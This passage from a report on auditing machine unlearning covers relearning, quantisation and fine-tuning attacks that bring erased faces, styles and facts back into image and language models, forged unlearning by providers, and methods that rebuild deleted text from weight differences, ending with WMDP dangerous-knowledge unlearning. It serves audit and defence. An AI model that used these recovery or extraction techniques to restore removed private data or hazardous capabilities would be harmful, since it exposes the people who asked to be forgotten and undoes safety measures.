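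Someone who doesn't know how the provider unlearned a fact can try both the most likely and the least likely answer, which still leaves only two candidates. The least likely answer is harder to get from a commercial service, because finding it requires scores for every permitted token. A service that returns scores for only the few most likely tokens will usually leave it out.

### What "effective" and "robust" mean

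Hu and colleagues summarise an audit with two numbers. They call an unlearned model α-effective and β-robust if

- its average error on the forgotten facts is at least α when someone questions it normally, and
- some auditing procedure reduces that error to β or less.

The name "β-robust" is misleading because a lower β means worse leakage. For the postcodes, α was 1 and β was about 0.03. The difference, about 0.97, measures how much the probe recovered.

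Taken literally, the definition would make every model 0-robust, because there is always some procedure that ignores the model and happens to print the right postcode. An auditor should therefore choose her procedure before she sees the answers. If she tries several procedures and reports only the best result, she should do the same for the control.

The same β can also mean different things for different facts. A blind guess has an average error of 0.875 for the eight blood types, but only about 0.49 for the years of birth. A β of 0.45 would be strong evidence that a model had kept people's blood types, but almost no evidence that it had kept their years of birth. The auditor should report β alongside the error that the same procedure produces on a model that never saw the records.

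## Training or compressing the model to see whether the person returns

Besides querying the model, an auditor who has its weights can train it a little further, or store the weights less precisely, and check whether its knowledge of the target person returns.

Training or compressing the model tests removal more directly than any prompt does. An auditor who can only change the input has to find one that the provider didn't block, and nobody can try every prompt. Further training can undo the block, even if the auditor doesn't know where it is. She may not need a copy of the weights, because some companies let customers train a hosted model on their own data.

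The result matters even if nobody is attacking the model. Providers keep training their models after release, people who download a model adapt it to their own pictures or documents, and many run a compressed copy because the full model doesn't fit on their hardware. Any of these steps could bring the person back by accident.

### Training on other people's faces

The return of Jennifer Aniston's face was one result of an experiment in which Suriyakumar and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with each of seven methods, then trained the resulting models on pictures of other, randomly chosen celebrities. The table shows how often a celebrity detector recognised the erased people when the prompt named them. SDD and EraseDiff retrain the model in broadly the same way as ESD, while SalUn and SHS first pick out the weights that matter most for the concept.

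| Method | After erasure | After training on other celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The researchers call this concept resurgence. SDD and SalUn had never erased the people very well, but EraseDiff's model went from a perfect erasure score to drawing them more than two-thirds of the time. In a smaller test with ten celebrities erased by MACE, people began to return after only 20 training steps on 250 pictures.

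As in Aniston's case, the new training pictures showed none of the erased people, so this is some of the best evidence of suppression for any image model. Detector error is unlikely to explain the result, since UCE's model went through the same kind of training and still scored only 0.4%.

UCE's result is harder to interpret. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE resists because its formula ties the name directly to a general idea such as "a person". They also say they focused on models that still worked well after erasure. But the UCE model in *Set You Straight* could no longer draw most of the celebrities it was meant to keep, so some of the resistance may come from damage to the model. UCE's edit also failed against a different probe, the learned word.

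An erased concept can also reappear in response to prompts for something else. After the researchers erased several kinds of object, including cars, and trained the model further, a prompt for an aeroplane sometimes produced a car. An auditor should therefore also check for the target's face in pictures generated from other people's names.

### Why unrelated pictures might bring her back

Training changes the weights along certain directions, which depend on the training data. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that the directions for other celebrities overlap with those that erasure suppressed, so training on one face partly reverses the change made to another. They prove a version of this for a much simpler model, in which a single matrix predicts the noise. With the noisy picture written as a·x₀ + b·n, as before, the push that training gives along the erased directions is at least

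2b√γ

where γ measures the overlap between the two sets of directions. The resulting change in the weights is at least

2b√γ / (a²λ + b²)

where λ is the largest variance of the new pictures along the erased directions. If the pictures hardly vary in those directions, a small push can produce a large change.

The idea is plausible, but the proof supports it less than the paper implies. γ is the smallest overlap between any direction in the new data and the erased concept. If the new data cover more directions than the concept does, at least one direction has no overlap, and the guaranteed push falls to zero. This would surely happen with a varied set of celebrity photographs and a single erased face. The proof also assumes that erasure left nothing along the erased directions. Anything that appears there afterwards would then have to come from the new pictures, but Aniston's face can only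 have come from the old weights. A better account would probably assume that the erasure was incomplete and that training on other faces repaired connections that all faces share.

### Training on the missing concept itself

Liu and Zhang trained models on pictures of the objects that had been erased from them. They used DreamBooth, which teaches an image model something new, such as a user's dog, by linking a few pictures to a rare word. After 500 training steps, an image classifier recognised ten kinds of erased object in 47% of pictures from ESD's model, up from 0.5%, and in 58% from UCE's model, up from 11%. The original model scored 75%. Restoring one of the objects, a cassette player, took about four minutes on a single graphics card.

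Liu and Zhang take this as a sign that the models had kept the concepts, but DreamBooth is designed to teach models things they don't know. After the training, UCE's model drew recognisable chain saws 98.5% of the time, compared with 77% for the original model before any erasure, so it had clearly learned something from the new pictures. The paper doesn't measure how much, which would require a control such as the same training on a model that had never seen a chain saw.

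Their other method reverses ESD's training, steering the prediction towards the concept instead of away from it. This raised ESD's score to 77%, slightly above the original model's. The paper's text suggests that the training signal came from the erased model, but its formula's notation indicates the model before erasure. If the formula is right, the researchers copied the concept back from a model that still had it.

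Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, tracked how an erased style returned over the course of further training. They added small LoRA modules to models that had erased Van Gogh's style and trained only those modules, one picture at a time for 100 steps, on pictures in his style generated by the original model. With their own method, CeFlune, the style was absent from 99% of pictures before this training, 6.5% after 50 steps and none after 100. With ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune, it was absent from between 1.5% and 18.5% of pictures after 100 steps. With AdvUnlearn, the share fell only from 92% to 72.5%.

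In the same paper, CeFlune had the best average result against five probes that work through the model's inputs, but its erasure of the style failed completely under training. Resistance to such probes therefore does not reliably predict whether an erasure will survive an update to the model.

The new modules were in the noise predictor, so training them left AdvUnlearn's altered text encoder unchanged, and they had to compensate for it. The style's slow return therefore doesn't show that AdvUnlearn had removed it. An auditor who also trained the text encoder might well see the style return much faster.

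These curves concern a painting style, which a model can probably learn from 100 pictures more easily than a face. There is also no curve for a model that was never trained on Van Gogh's paintings.

### Reminding a language model

With text, researchers can avoid teaching the model the answer by training it on some facts and testing it on others. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. For each author, they chose one book, removed every question that mentioned it, and trained the model on some of the remaining questions. The model had originally attributed "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan" to Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After unlearning, it gave the second title as "Tensor Law". After training on questions about the first book alone, it gave "Le Petit Sultan" again.

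The missing titles came back more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often when the unlearning had gone further. Beyond about 40 training steps, the recovery rate fell whatever the starting point, so an auditor should test the model at intervals and not only at the end.

The team repeated the test with Harry Potter. A model that had unlearned the books named "Emily" as the champion of the house-elves. After the researchers trained it on passages that mentioned neither "Hermione" nor "Granger", it answered "Hermione Granger". They also ran a control that most of these studies lack, in which they gave the same training to a model that had never learned the facts. That model recovered 0% of them, so the unlearned model's recovered answers must have come from its own weights.

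How much forgotten information returns depends heavily on the training data. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several mixtures on TOFU and found that mixing the forgotten facts with facts the model was meant to keep brought back the most, while indirect material brought back little. Weak recovery with one mixture is therefore little evidence about the others. The comparison used a single pass through the data at a low learning rate (the size of each training step), so the result for indirect material is only limited reassurance for providers.

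Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a stricter definition of removal. Suppose that Emma Harris, one of the invented people in an earlier test, had been born in 1981 instead of 1980. If unlearning really removes her year of birth, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Formally, with Y for the fact and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning,

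I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

The test used facts that could not be worked out from one another, such as the years of unconnected twentieth-century events. The forgotten facts were divided into five groups of 157, and the unlearned model was trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. If unlearning had removed the facts, this training should not help the model date the events in the fifth group. If unlearning had only suppressed the answers, the training should also bring back those in the fifth group.

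For facts learned in the original training, every method that left the model in good condition failed under retraining. The retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model after the same extra training. The tests were multiple choice, so guessing alone would produce part of this ratio. If the original scored 80% on questions with four options, guessing would give a ratio of 31%, and a ratio of 88% would mean that the model had regained about 83% of the gap between guessing and the original.

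Deeb and Roger also taught a model random birthdays for invented people and then tried to remove those birthdays. Their results suggest that facts added this way are easier to remove than facts from the original training. Most experiments on forgetting people in language models, including TOFU and the one on 400 people with made-up postcodes, use invented people, so they may overstate how easily a model can forget real ones.

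An auditor can apply the same design to one person by training the model on half of the known facts about her and asking about the rest. Her postcode and blood type can be split between the two halves, but her employer and job can't, because one gives away the other. A provider that has removed many people with the same method could instead train on the others' facts and test on hers, without training the model on anything about her.

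### A model that recognises faces

Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, tested whether further training brings back a removed person in a model that names the person in a photograph. They chose ten celebrities the model already recognised and removed three. They then trained the model on increasing shares of the photographs used for the removal, with the original model's answers as labels.

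Training on 1% of the photographs, about a dozen, undid more than 80% of the forgetting produced by a method called SLUG. The forgetting produced by Mmunlearner, which updates only selected weights, lasted until the training used 50% of the photographs, or 75% when the question was reworded. Training on up to 1,000 pictures unrelated to the ten people did not restore the model's recognition of any of them, and made it worse at recognising the celebrities it was meant to keep. The resurgence experiments used other celebrities' faces, so this result doesn't contradict them.

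Lin and colleagues count SLUG as a failure and Mmunlearner as the most robust method, but they trained the models on both the faces and the names. A model never trained on the three people before might also learn to tell them apart from a dozen labelled photographs. A capable model should not need hundreds of photographs to learn three new faces, so Mmunlearner may have made these people harder to learn than strangers. Neither result can be compared with real forgetting without a model that had never been trained on them.

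### Rounding the weights

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. The program divides the range of the weights into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest one. With N bits, the step is

Δ = largest weight / 2ᴺ⁻¹

ignoring signs. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 30 to 31. With 4 bits, both values round to 25, and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to 29.7 and 31.3, and it survives. A change of 1 crosses a rounding boundary for only about one weight in 25 at 4 bits, so compression can restore most of the old model.

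In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), unlearning methods with a retain loss left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. The table gives one of the paper's measures, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a model's continuations of passages from the Harry Potter novels match the originals.

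| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with ordinary retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with KL | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The reference model was never trained on the novels, and rounding hardly changed its score, so the jumps in the last three rows come from knowledge still in the weights. At full precision, gradient ascent with KL had looked almost exactly like the reference.

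In 2026, Hu, Tian and colleagues tried the same compression on models trained to forget the private records of invented people, and recovered almost nothing. After gradient difference, the error on years of birth was 0.69 at full precision and 0.68 at 4 bits. After NPO, it was 0.50 at both. They attribute the contrast to private records being short, structured and unconnected to one another.

The size of the weight changes is a more likely explanation. The benchmarks behind the 2024 work used learning rates of 0.00001 or less to avoid damaging the model. Hu, Tian and colleagues used rates between 0.0002 and 0.001, at least 20 times as large, and bigger changes are more likely to survive rounding. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' own remedy supports this. They raised the learning rate and changed only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. Gradient ascent with KL then scored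 16.6 at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits. The two studies aren't exactly comparable, because the later one trained LoRA modules, which usually need higher rates. Nobody has yet varied the rate alone on the private records.

Rounding the weights can also hide information that a better probe would recover at full precision. After unlearning with gradient difference, choosing the least likely digits recovered social insurance numbers with an error of 0.16 at full precision, but 0.82 at 4 bits. An auditor should test both the full model and every compressed version that the provider releases.

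### A relearning test with its controls

If the target returns after the model is trained on other people, as Aniston did, the model had not forgotten her. If she doesn't, the auditor can train the model on pictures of her and measure how many steps it takes for her to return. Deeb and Roger point out that this number means little without something to compare it with.

The figures in this example are invented. The auditor takes 20 photographs of the target and 20 of a new person whom neither model has seen. She uses the same settings for every training run, generates 200 portraits after every five steps, and records the step at which half of them match the person in the photographs. The columns show four possible outcomes, in training steps.

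| Training run | Residue | Quick learner | Resistant model | Damaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered model, target | 40 | 40 | 600 | 300 |
| Model that never knew her, target | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Altered model, new person | 190 | 45 | 190 | 900 |

In the "residue" column, the altered model learns the target in 40 steps, while a model never trained on her needs 200. This gap is evidence that the altered model retained some information about her. The altered model needs 190 steps to learn a new person, so it doesn't learn every face that quickly.

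The quick learner has the same gap between the first two rows, but it learns a stranger almost as fast as the target, so there is no sign that it remembers the target. A provider's other updates could easily have made the model better at learning faces.

The resistant model takes three times as long to learn the target as to learn someone who was never in its training data. The test finds no knowledge of her that training can quickly recover, but the slower learning shows that the model still handles her differently from a new person. MMUnlearner may be an example of this.

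The damaged model would pass if the auditor looked only at the first two rows, because it learns the target more slowly than the model never trained on her. But it takes three times as long to learn a new person as to learn the target, which suggests that some of her likeness survived and that general damage is hiding it. Teaching the new person to the model never trained on the target would show whether the new face is simply harder to learn.

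The auditor will seldom have a version of a large image model that was never trained on the target. Instead, the auditor can compare the target with more people who are new to the model, are of similar age, sex and ethnicity, and have photographs of similar quality. Suppose the auditor trains the altered model separately on the target and on 19 of these people. If the model kept nothing of the target, and the target's face is no easier to learn than the others, there is a one in 20 chance that the model learns to reproduce the target soonest.

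The auditor should choose the learning rate, the number of photographs and the layers to train before she sees any results for the target. If she tries several settings and keeps the one that brings the target back fastest, she must do the same for every comparison person. At least one setting should train the layers that the provider changed, since AdvUnlearn resisted training that did not update its text encoder.

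## Checking a provider that may not be telling the truth

All the tests so far are valid only if the auditor is testing the provider's real model and seeing its real answers. A dishonest provider has easier options than unlearning. It could give the auditor a carefully unlearned copy and keep serving the old model to customers, or it could recognise the auditor's questions and fake the answers to those alone, most crudely with a name filter.

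### Forged answers

In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built two such forgeries for image classifiers, which assign each picture to a category or person from a fixed list.

A provider can fake the removal of a whole category or person by retraining only the model's last layer, which turns its analysis of a picture into probabilities. The layers that do the analysis stay unchanged, but pictures of the removed person now get nearly the same probability for every name. If the request is to remove particular pictures, the provider can leave the whole model unchanged and add a lookup table that recognises those pictures when someone submits them. The system then returns the probabilities the model gave for another picture from the same category that it had never trained on.

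The researchers ran three checks that use only a model's answers. They measured accuracy on the removed data, compared the probabilities before and after, and ran the stronger, record-by-record kind of membership inference. The forgeries passed 97.0% of the time for whole categories and 97.7% for individual pictures.

Better statistics would not solve this. As Zhou and colleagues prove, if a forged service gives every answer with the same probability as an honestly unlearned one, no calculation on the answers can separate them. If the match is imperfect, asking more questions may help. Suppose the probabilities of the two services' answers to any one question differ by at most ε in total. After T questions, the auditor's chances of accepting the two services can differ by at most

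1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

With ε = 0.0001, that is about 10 percentage points after 1,000 questions.

The lookup table matches only the exact pictures in the request. A different photograph of the same person would presumably get the old model's real output, so an auditor should withhold some of the target's photographs from the provider. That wouldn't expose the other forgery, which affects every picture the model recognises as that person.

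### Comparing the model's insides

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, called RUV, compares the activations of the old and new models. The auditor runs the same pictures through both and measures four changes for each picture:

- which units respond most strongly
- how far the whole list of activations has turned
- which other pictures have the most similar activations
- how closely the picture still sits with others of its category

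Any further training shifts activations a little, so the auditor takes the same measurements on pictures the model was meant to keep. A program then shuffles the labels "removed" and "kept" many times to see how large a gap chance produces. RUV accepts the removal only if at least two of the four gaps are larger than chance would explain.

The audit gave the right verdict in 98.9% of cases for whole categories and 94.9% for individual pictures, and rejected more than 99% of the forgeries. It is less reliable at detecting a provider who removes only some of what was requested. In one experiment, the researchers removed only some of the requested pictures and audited the model as if they had removed them all.

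| Share of the request carried out | Accepted, whole category | Accepted, individual pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| All | 99.6% | 96.1% |

A provider that skipped a quarter of the pictures would usually pass.

RUV also tests whether unlearning took place, which is a weaker test than whether the knowledge is gone. When Zhou and colleagues evaluated RUV, they counted every completed run of a standard unlearning method as a genuine removal. One of those methods was SalUn. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that image generators could again produce most of the celebrities SalUn had erased after being trained on other faces.

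The more serious limit is that RUV assumes the activations come from the model under audit, and it does not establish that customers get the same model. A provider could pass by unlearning one copy for the auditor and serving the old one to customers. An auditor who holds the weights can look for this by running the same prompts on their own copy and, through anonymous accounts, on the public service. If the service lets users fix the starting noise and the settings, two copies of the same image model should return nearly the same picture.

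Zhou and colleagues tested RUV only on image classifiers and named generative models as future work. Other checks focus on the deletion procedure, and most experiments on them also used classifiers.

| Check | When someone has to arrange it | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in the person's own data | Before the original training | Image and text classifiers |
| Marks in the deletion request | With the request | Image classifiers |
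| Replaying the training records | Before retraining | Image classifiers |
| Comparing old and new probabilities | After unlearning | Language models |

### Marks planted before training

A person who thinks she may later want her data deleted can mark it before handing it over. In *Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022), each volunteer picks four pixels and a false label, sets those pixels to a fixed value in half of her pictures, and gives these pictures the false label. A classifier trained on them learns to give that label whenever the pattern is present, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changes. After asking for deletion, the volunteer submits n new pictures with the pattern and counts how often the classifier returns the false label.

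Let p be the chance of the false label if the provider kept her data, and q the chance if it deleted them. She can estimate p before asking for deletion, and q by trying a pattern the model has never seen. She then accuses the provider if she gets more than t hits. The chance of accusing an honest provider is

α = Σ C(n, k)·qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k > t

and the chance of missing a dishonest one is

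β = Σ C(n, k)·pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k ≤ t

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, p was 95.7% and q was 7.8%. With 30 test pictures, nine hits are enough to accuse the provider, because an honest one would produce that many only about three times in 10,000.

Sommer and colleagues also test their check against a provider that tries to defeat it. With Neural Cleanse, the defense shown in the table, the provider reconstructs hidden patterns and trains the model to ignore them. The provider can also use SPECTRE to find and discard suspicious training pictures, then retrain.

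| Provider's defence | False label, data kept | False label, data deleted | Chance of missing a dishonest provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 7.8% | 4 in 10²⁴ |
| Neural Cleanse | 75.9% | 11.0% | 1 in 7 million |
| SPECTRE | 59.4% | 7.3% | 1 in 3,600 |

These results are very strong for a test that needs only the model's final answers. The queries must be anonymous, since a provider that knew who was asking could answer her with a separate model. The researchers suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission could recruit volunteers to check companies such as Clearview AI, which collected pictures of millions of people.

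The marks come too late for someone who already wants to be forgotten, and they cover only the pictures she marked, not other people's pictures of her. If the provider removed the mark completely but kept everything else, the test result would falsely indicate a deletion.

### Marks hidden in the deletion request

*EVE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the unlearning request, so the user doesn't need to plan ahead. The user picks some unrelated pictures that the model classifies correctly. She then makes small changes to the pictures she wants removed, so that unlearning them pushes the model's weights towards misclassifying the unrelated ones. If the model's answers on the unrelated pictures change after the request, the provider must have run the unlearning procedure on what she sent.

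The check worked on four image collections. After unlearning, the model got all the chosen pictures wrong. Preparing and running the check took less than 13 seconds.

The statistical test in the paper is too generous, though. It compares the observed error rate a with the rate b expected from guessing, which is 90% with ten categories, and confirms unlearning after m questions if

√(m − 1)·(a − b) − t·√(a − a²) > 0

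where t depends on the desired confidence. When every answer is wrong, a = 1 and the second term vanishes, so two questions are enough at any confidence level. A model that guessed at random would get both wrong 81% of the time. It would take 29 wrong answers in a row to bring that below 5%. The real evidence is better than this suggests, since the old model seldom got these pictures wrong, but an auditor should compare the results with the old model's error rate.

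EVE works only with approximate unlearning, and the user and provider have to agree on the method in advance. If a provider did the ideal thing and retrained without the stored originals, it would never train on the altered copies, so its model would show no sign of the mark. The user also has to calculate how unlearning will change the model's weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone without access to the weights could first build an imitation of the model by querying it, but few private individuals could do this.

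### Replaying the training records

A provider that claims to have retrained without someone's data could show its working. Thudi and colleagues proposed this in 2022, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*. The provider logs the weights w, the batch of training data d and the update rule g at each step. An auditor repeats the steps and checks that no batch contains a deleted record and that

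‖wₜ − g(wₜ₋₁, dₜ)‖ ≤ tolerance

The tolerance allows for small numerical differences between machines.

Thudi and colleagues also showed how to forge such a log. If a batch contained the target's photograph, the provider can search the rest of its data for a batch without her that changes the weights in almost the same way, and record that batch instead. The logged weights are still those of the model that trained on her, but the step passes because recomputing it with the substitute batch gives weights within the tolerance.

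Replaying every training step takes as much computation as retraining, so an auditor might check a random sample of steps, but this can easily miss one person's pictures. If 100 of a billion training pictures show the person and each batch holds 2,048, about one step in 5,000 includes one of those pictures. A check of 1,000 random steps would have only an 18% chance of including any of those steps.

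Zhang and colleagues point out that Thudi's forgery leaves the weights in the log unchanged, which an auditor could notice after several deletion requests. They built a version that alters the weights slightly at each step. They also tried a more elaborate method. The provider retrains without the deleted pictures, but either replaces each one with the most similar remaining picture or picks batches that change the weights in nearly the same way as the original batches. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The second column shows how well the model classified the deleted pictures, as a score out of 100. The last column uses Sommer and colleagues' planted marks.

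| What the provider did | Score on deleted pictures | Passes a replay | Passes the planted-mark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the old model | 100 | – | Almost never |
| Retrained honestly | 83.6 | Yes | 99.8% |
| Forged the log | 100 | Only with a tolerance | Almost never |
| Retrained on lookalikes | 82.4 to 83.8 | Yes, exactly | 99.7% |

A provider can forge a training log to claim it deleted pictures that its model still classifies perfectly. Marks planted in the pictures expose this fraud. But a provider that retrains the model on similar pictures passes both the log check and the planted-mark check, and Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that no strict guarantee of deletion is possible.

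The paper's own figures support a less bleak view. The honestly retrained model scored 83.1 on pictures that no model had trained on, so the lookalike model handled the deleted pictures much like any others it had never seen. When the researchers made the deleted data very unbalanced between categories, the lookalike method produced a better model overall, scoring up to 77 on new pictures against 65 for honest retraining. Its score on the deleted pictures rose only from 24 to 26, well within the variation between runs. There is therefore little sign that the model keeps the deleted pictures, and the provider still has to pay for the retraining. An auditor who wants to rule out the trick could supply the random seed that decides the batches.

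### Proofs, certificates and separable training

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways of removing the tolerance that forgers exploit. Weng and colleagues run the unlearning inside trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that can produce evidence of what it has computed. Eisenhofer and colleagues use cryptographic proofs called SNARKs, which let anyone confirm a long calculation without repeating it.

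Either would defeat the forged log. But a proof covers only the calculation it describes. It can show that the provider removed certain records from a dataset and trained on the rest, but not that the rest contained no other pictures of the target. The auditor also needs evidence that customers are using the model the proof covers.

Certified removal provides a mathematical guarantee that an unlearning method's result is close to the retrained reference. The guarantee applies to the method, so the auditor still has to establish that the provider ran it as specified and that the model meets the proof's assumptions. Bogen and colleagues noted that the methods with such proofs don't transfer readily to generative models.

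The auditor also has less training to replay if the provider trained the model in separable shards, as in SISA. This advantage may disappear when the model has to forget a person. If a provider has spread 100 pictures of her at random over 20 shards, nearly all 20 will contain at least one and need retraining. SISA helps much more if the provider groups the records by person at the start, which is feasible for customers' accounts but hardly feasible for pictures collected from the web.

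### Evidence that the provider computes itself

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want providers of language models to be able to show each person that something has changed. For every deleted text, the provider calculates the average over its tokens of

log p_old − log p_new

This gap should be large for deleted texts and near zero for the rest. The audit score is the chance that a randomly chosen deleted text has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retained one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

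Some unlearning methods leave no clear gap, so Tiwary and colleagues train the model further to create one. They aim for an average gap of at least 6, which makes each token of a deleted text about 400 times less likely than before. That figure isn't based on a model that never saw the text. The extra training would make the removal obvious to users, so the second part of the method hides it. The service drafts each answer with the *old* model, measures the gap, and discards the draft if the gap is too large. It then tries again with the rejected words blocked.

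On TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, this raised the average audit score of eleven unlearning methods from 0.94 to nearly 1 when the model had to forget 10% of the authors. On news articles, it also lowered the average score for knowledge the model should keep, from 0.57 to 0.38.

This is weak evidence of removal because the provider computes the score itself, and the old model still writes the answers, with all its information about the person intact. At best, the system supports a claim that the information is blocked. Tiwary and colleagues also warn that anyone who obtained the weights could use the deliberately widened gap to extract the data people had asked to delete.

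### Finding out who was erased

Even without a deliberate gap, a provider that edits a public model and releases the result can reveal whom it erased, because anyone can compare the two versions.

UCE, for example, erases a person by adding a matrix to the old weights, and this matrix has its strongest effect on the target's name. An outsider can subtract the old weights from the new, apply the difference to the text vector of each name on a list, and see which name gives the largest result. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a tool called TRACER, which works without knowing the erasure method. TRACER discounts whatever all the words on the list have in common, picks the word that best explains the change in the weights, then looks for the word that best explains the rest. It stops when no remaining word stands out, and the number of words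 it has picked is its count of erased concepts.

Deng and colleagues tested TRACER on models that had erased common objects, using a list of 1,000 names that takes seconds to search. When ESD had erased five objects and TRACER was given that number, it found all five in all 50 models. Comparing pictures from before and after erasure found only 16% of the erased objects. TRACER also identified single objects erased by AdvUnlearn and STEREO every time, so training a model to resist probes doesn't hide what the provider removed.

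People may be harder to identify than objects, because many share a first name or surname, and a name can be found only if it is on the list. But someone who suspects that a particular woman asked for removal already knows which name to try.

An auditor can use the same method to check a provider's claim that it has edited a model to remove her. If the weights show no trace of an edit aimed at her name, the auditor should ask what the provider changed. A clear trace shows that the provider aimed an edit at her, but not that the edit worked.

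### Rebuilding the deleted text

Comparing a language model before and after deletion can reveal the deleted text. *TRACE* (2026), which is unrelated to TRACER, describes a method that needs the old and new weights but no information about what the provider deleted.

A language model stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary. Unlearning changes the vectors of the tokens it trains on, so comparing the two versions gives a short list of words that the deleted text probably contained. The program strings these together one at a time and keeps the sequences with the highest values of

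(perplexity_new − perplexity_old) / perplexity_oldᴬ

Perplexity is low when a model gives a text a high probability, and the exponent A grows with the length of the sequence. With made-up numbers and A = 2, a deleted sentence whose perplexity rose from 2 to 20 would score 4.5, while an ordinary sentence whose perplexity rose from 10 to 11 would score 0.01.

After NPO removed eight TOFU records from a model with 7 billion weights, the program recovered 94% of them with every word present and in order. A search that used only the old model recovered 29%. When NPO removed 128 records at once, the program still recovered 73%. Rounding the new weights to 4 bits made almost no difference in a similar test on another benchmark.

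These models had trained on the deleted texts shortly beforehand, and repetition made recovery much easier. For a smaller model, recovery rose from 51% after four passes through the data to 84% after six. A fact that a model learned from one obscure web page should be much harder to recover.

The attack can work without the weights, using only the token probabilities from both versions. Recovery for the small model was then 55%, compared with 76% with the weights. So a company that keeps an old version of its service running beside the new one may expose the deleted text, if both return enough probabilities.

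Even exact retraining doesn't remove the risk. *TRACE* recovered far less after retraining, but still rebuilt a small fraction of the records completely. It also cites a 2025 attack by Wu and colleagues on exactly retrained models, which starts from the opening words of a deleted text and uses the difference between the original and retrained models to recover the rest. Although the retrained model may retain nothing of the text, the original still contains it, and an attacker can compare the two to find which of the many stored passages was removed.

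### Old copies and published results

A provider should treat an old model as a copy of all the data the provider has since removed. If model weights can contain personal data, as the European Data Protection Board holds, keeping the old model may itself conflict with the erasure request.

However, auditors need the old model as the positive control, and RUV can't run without it. A reasonable compromise would be for the provider to keep one copy under restricted access, let the auditor run the tests where it is stored, and delete it on a fixed date along with backups and intermediate versions. A provider that must be able to restore an earlier version should first apply the same removals to that version.

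No one can recall weights that the public has already downloaded. The provider can make it harder to compare the old weights with the new ones by releasing a removal together with other training, instead of publishing a new version for each request. In the TRACE experiments, further training on up to 500 other texts reduced the recovery of deleted text but didn't stop it.

Published audit results can do similar harm. A report that gives the target's name and the two version numbers reveals that she asked to be forgotten and which models to compare. Publishing a successful probe is worse, since the 768 numbers of a learned word may be all that someone else needs to generate her face. An auditor can publish the recovery rates, controls and method without her name. The auditor can then give the working prompts and vectors only to the provider and, if others need to check the result, to a regulator.

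## When what was removed is a dangerous capability

Developers also use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from language models, such as knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Many of the methods and probes are the same as those used for information about a person, but evidence that would be enough to show that a model has forgotten a woman's postcode may not be enough to show that it has forgotten dangerous knowledge.

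### How the two cases differ

Hu and colleagues contrast isolated private details, such as a postcode, with knowledge of how to carry out a cyberattack, which is closely tied to ordinary computer security. A model that has lost the dangerous facts may be able to infer them from harmless ones. Removing all the harmless ones too would leave the model with little knowledge of science.

The forget set is also different. With a person, the provider can at least try to list the records that mention her. For a capability, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) defines the forget set as a collection of examples that show the unwanted ability, none of which need come from the original training data. The ideal reference is a model trained on the same data minus everything directly related to that ability. Someone has to decide what "directly related" covers, and a virology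 textbook could be kept or removed.

Few people have both the skill and the motive to retrain a model to recover one private individual's postcode. But a weapons capability could attract well-funded groups with expert staff, and a single successful recovery might be disastrous.

### The WMDP test and its first results

Most research on removing dangerous knowledge uses a test called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced both the test and RMU, the method that scrambles a model's activations on the forget set. Experts wrote the test's multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and the work cost more than $200,000. An early version had 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives the number as 3,668.

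The questions are a proxy, covering material that leads up to the dangerous knowledge or lies close to it, because publishing the knowledge itself would help attackers. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't show that a model could combine what it knows to do so. To check the proxy, the researchers withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on those as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

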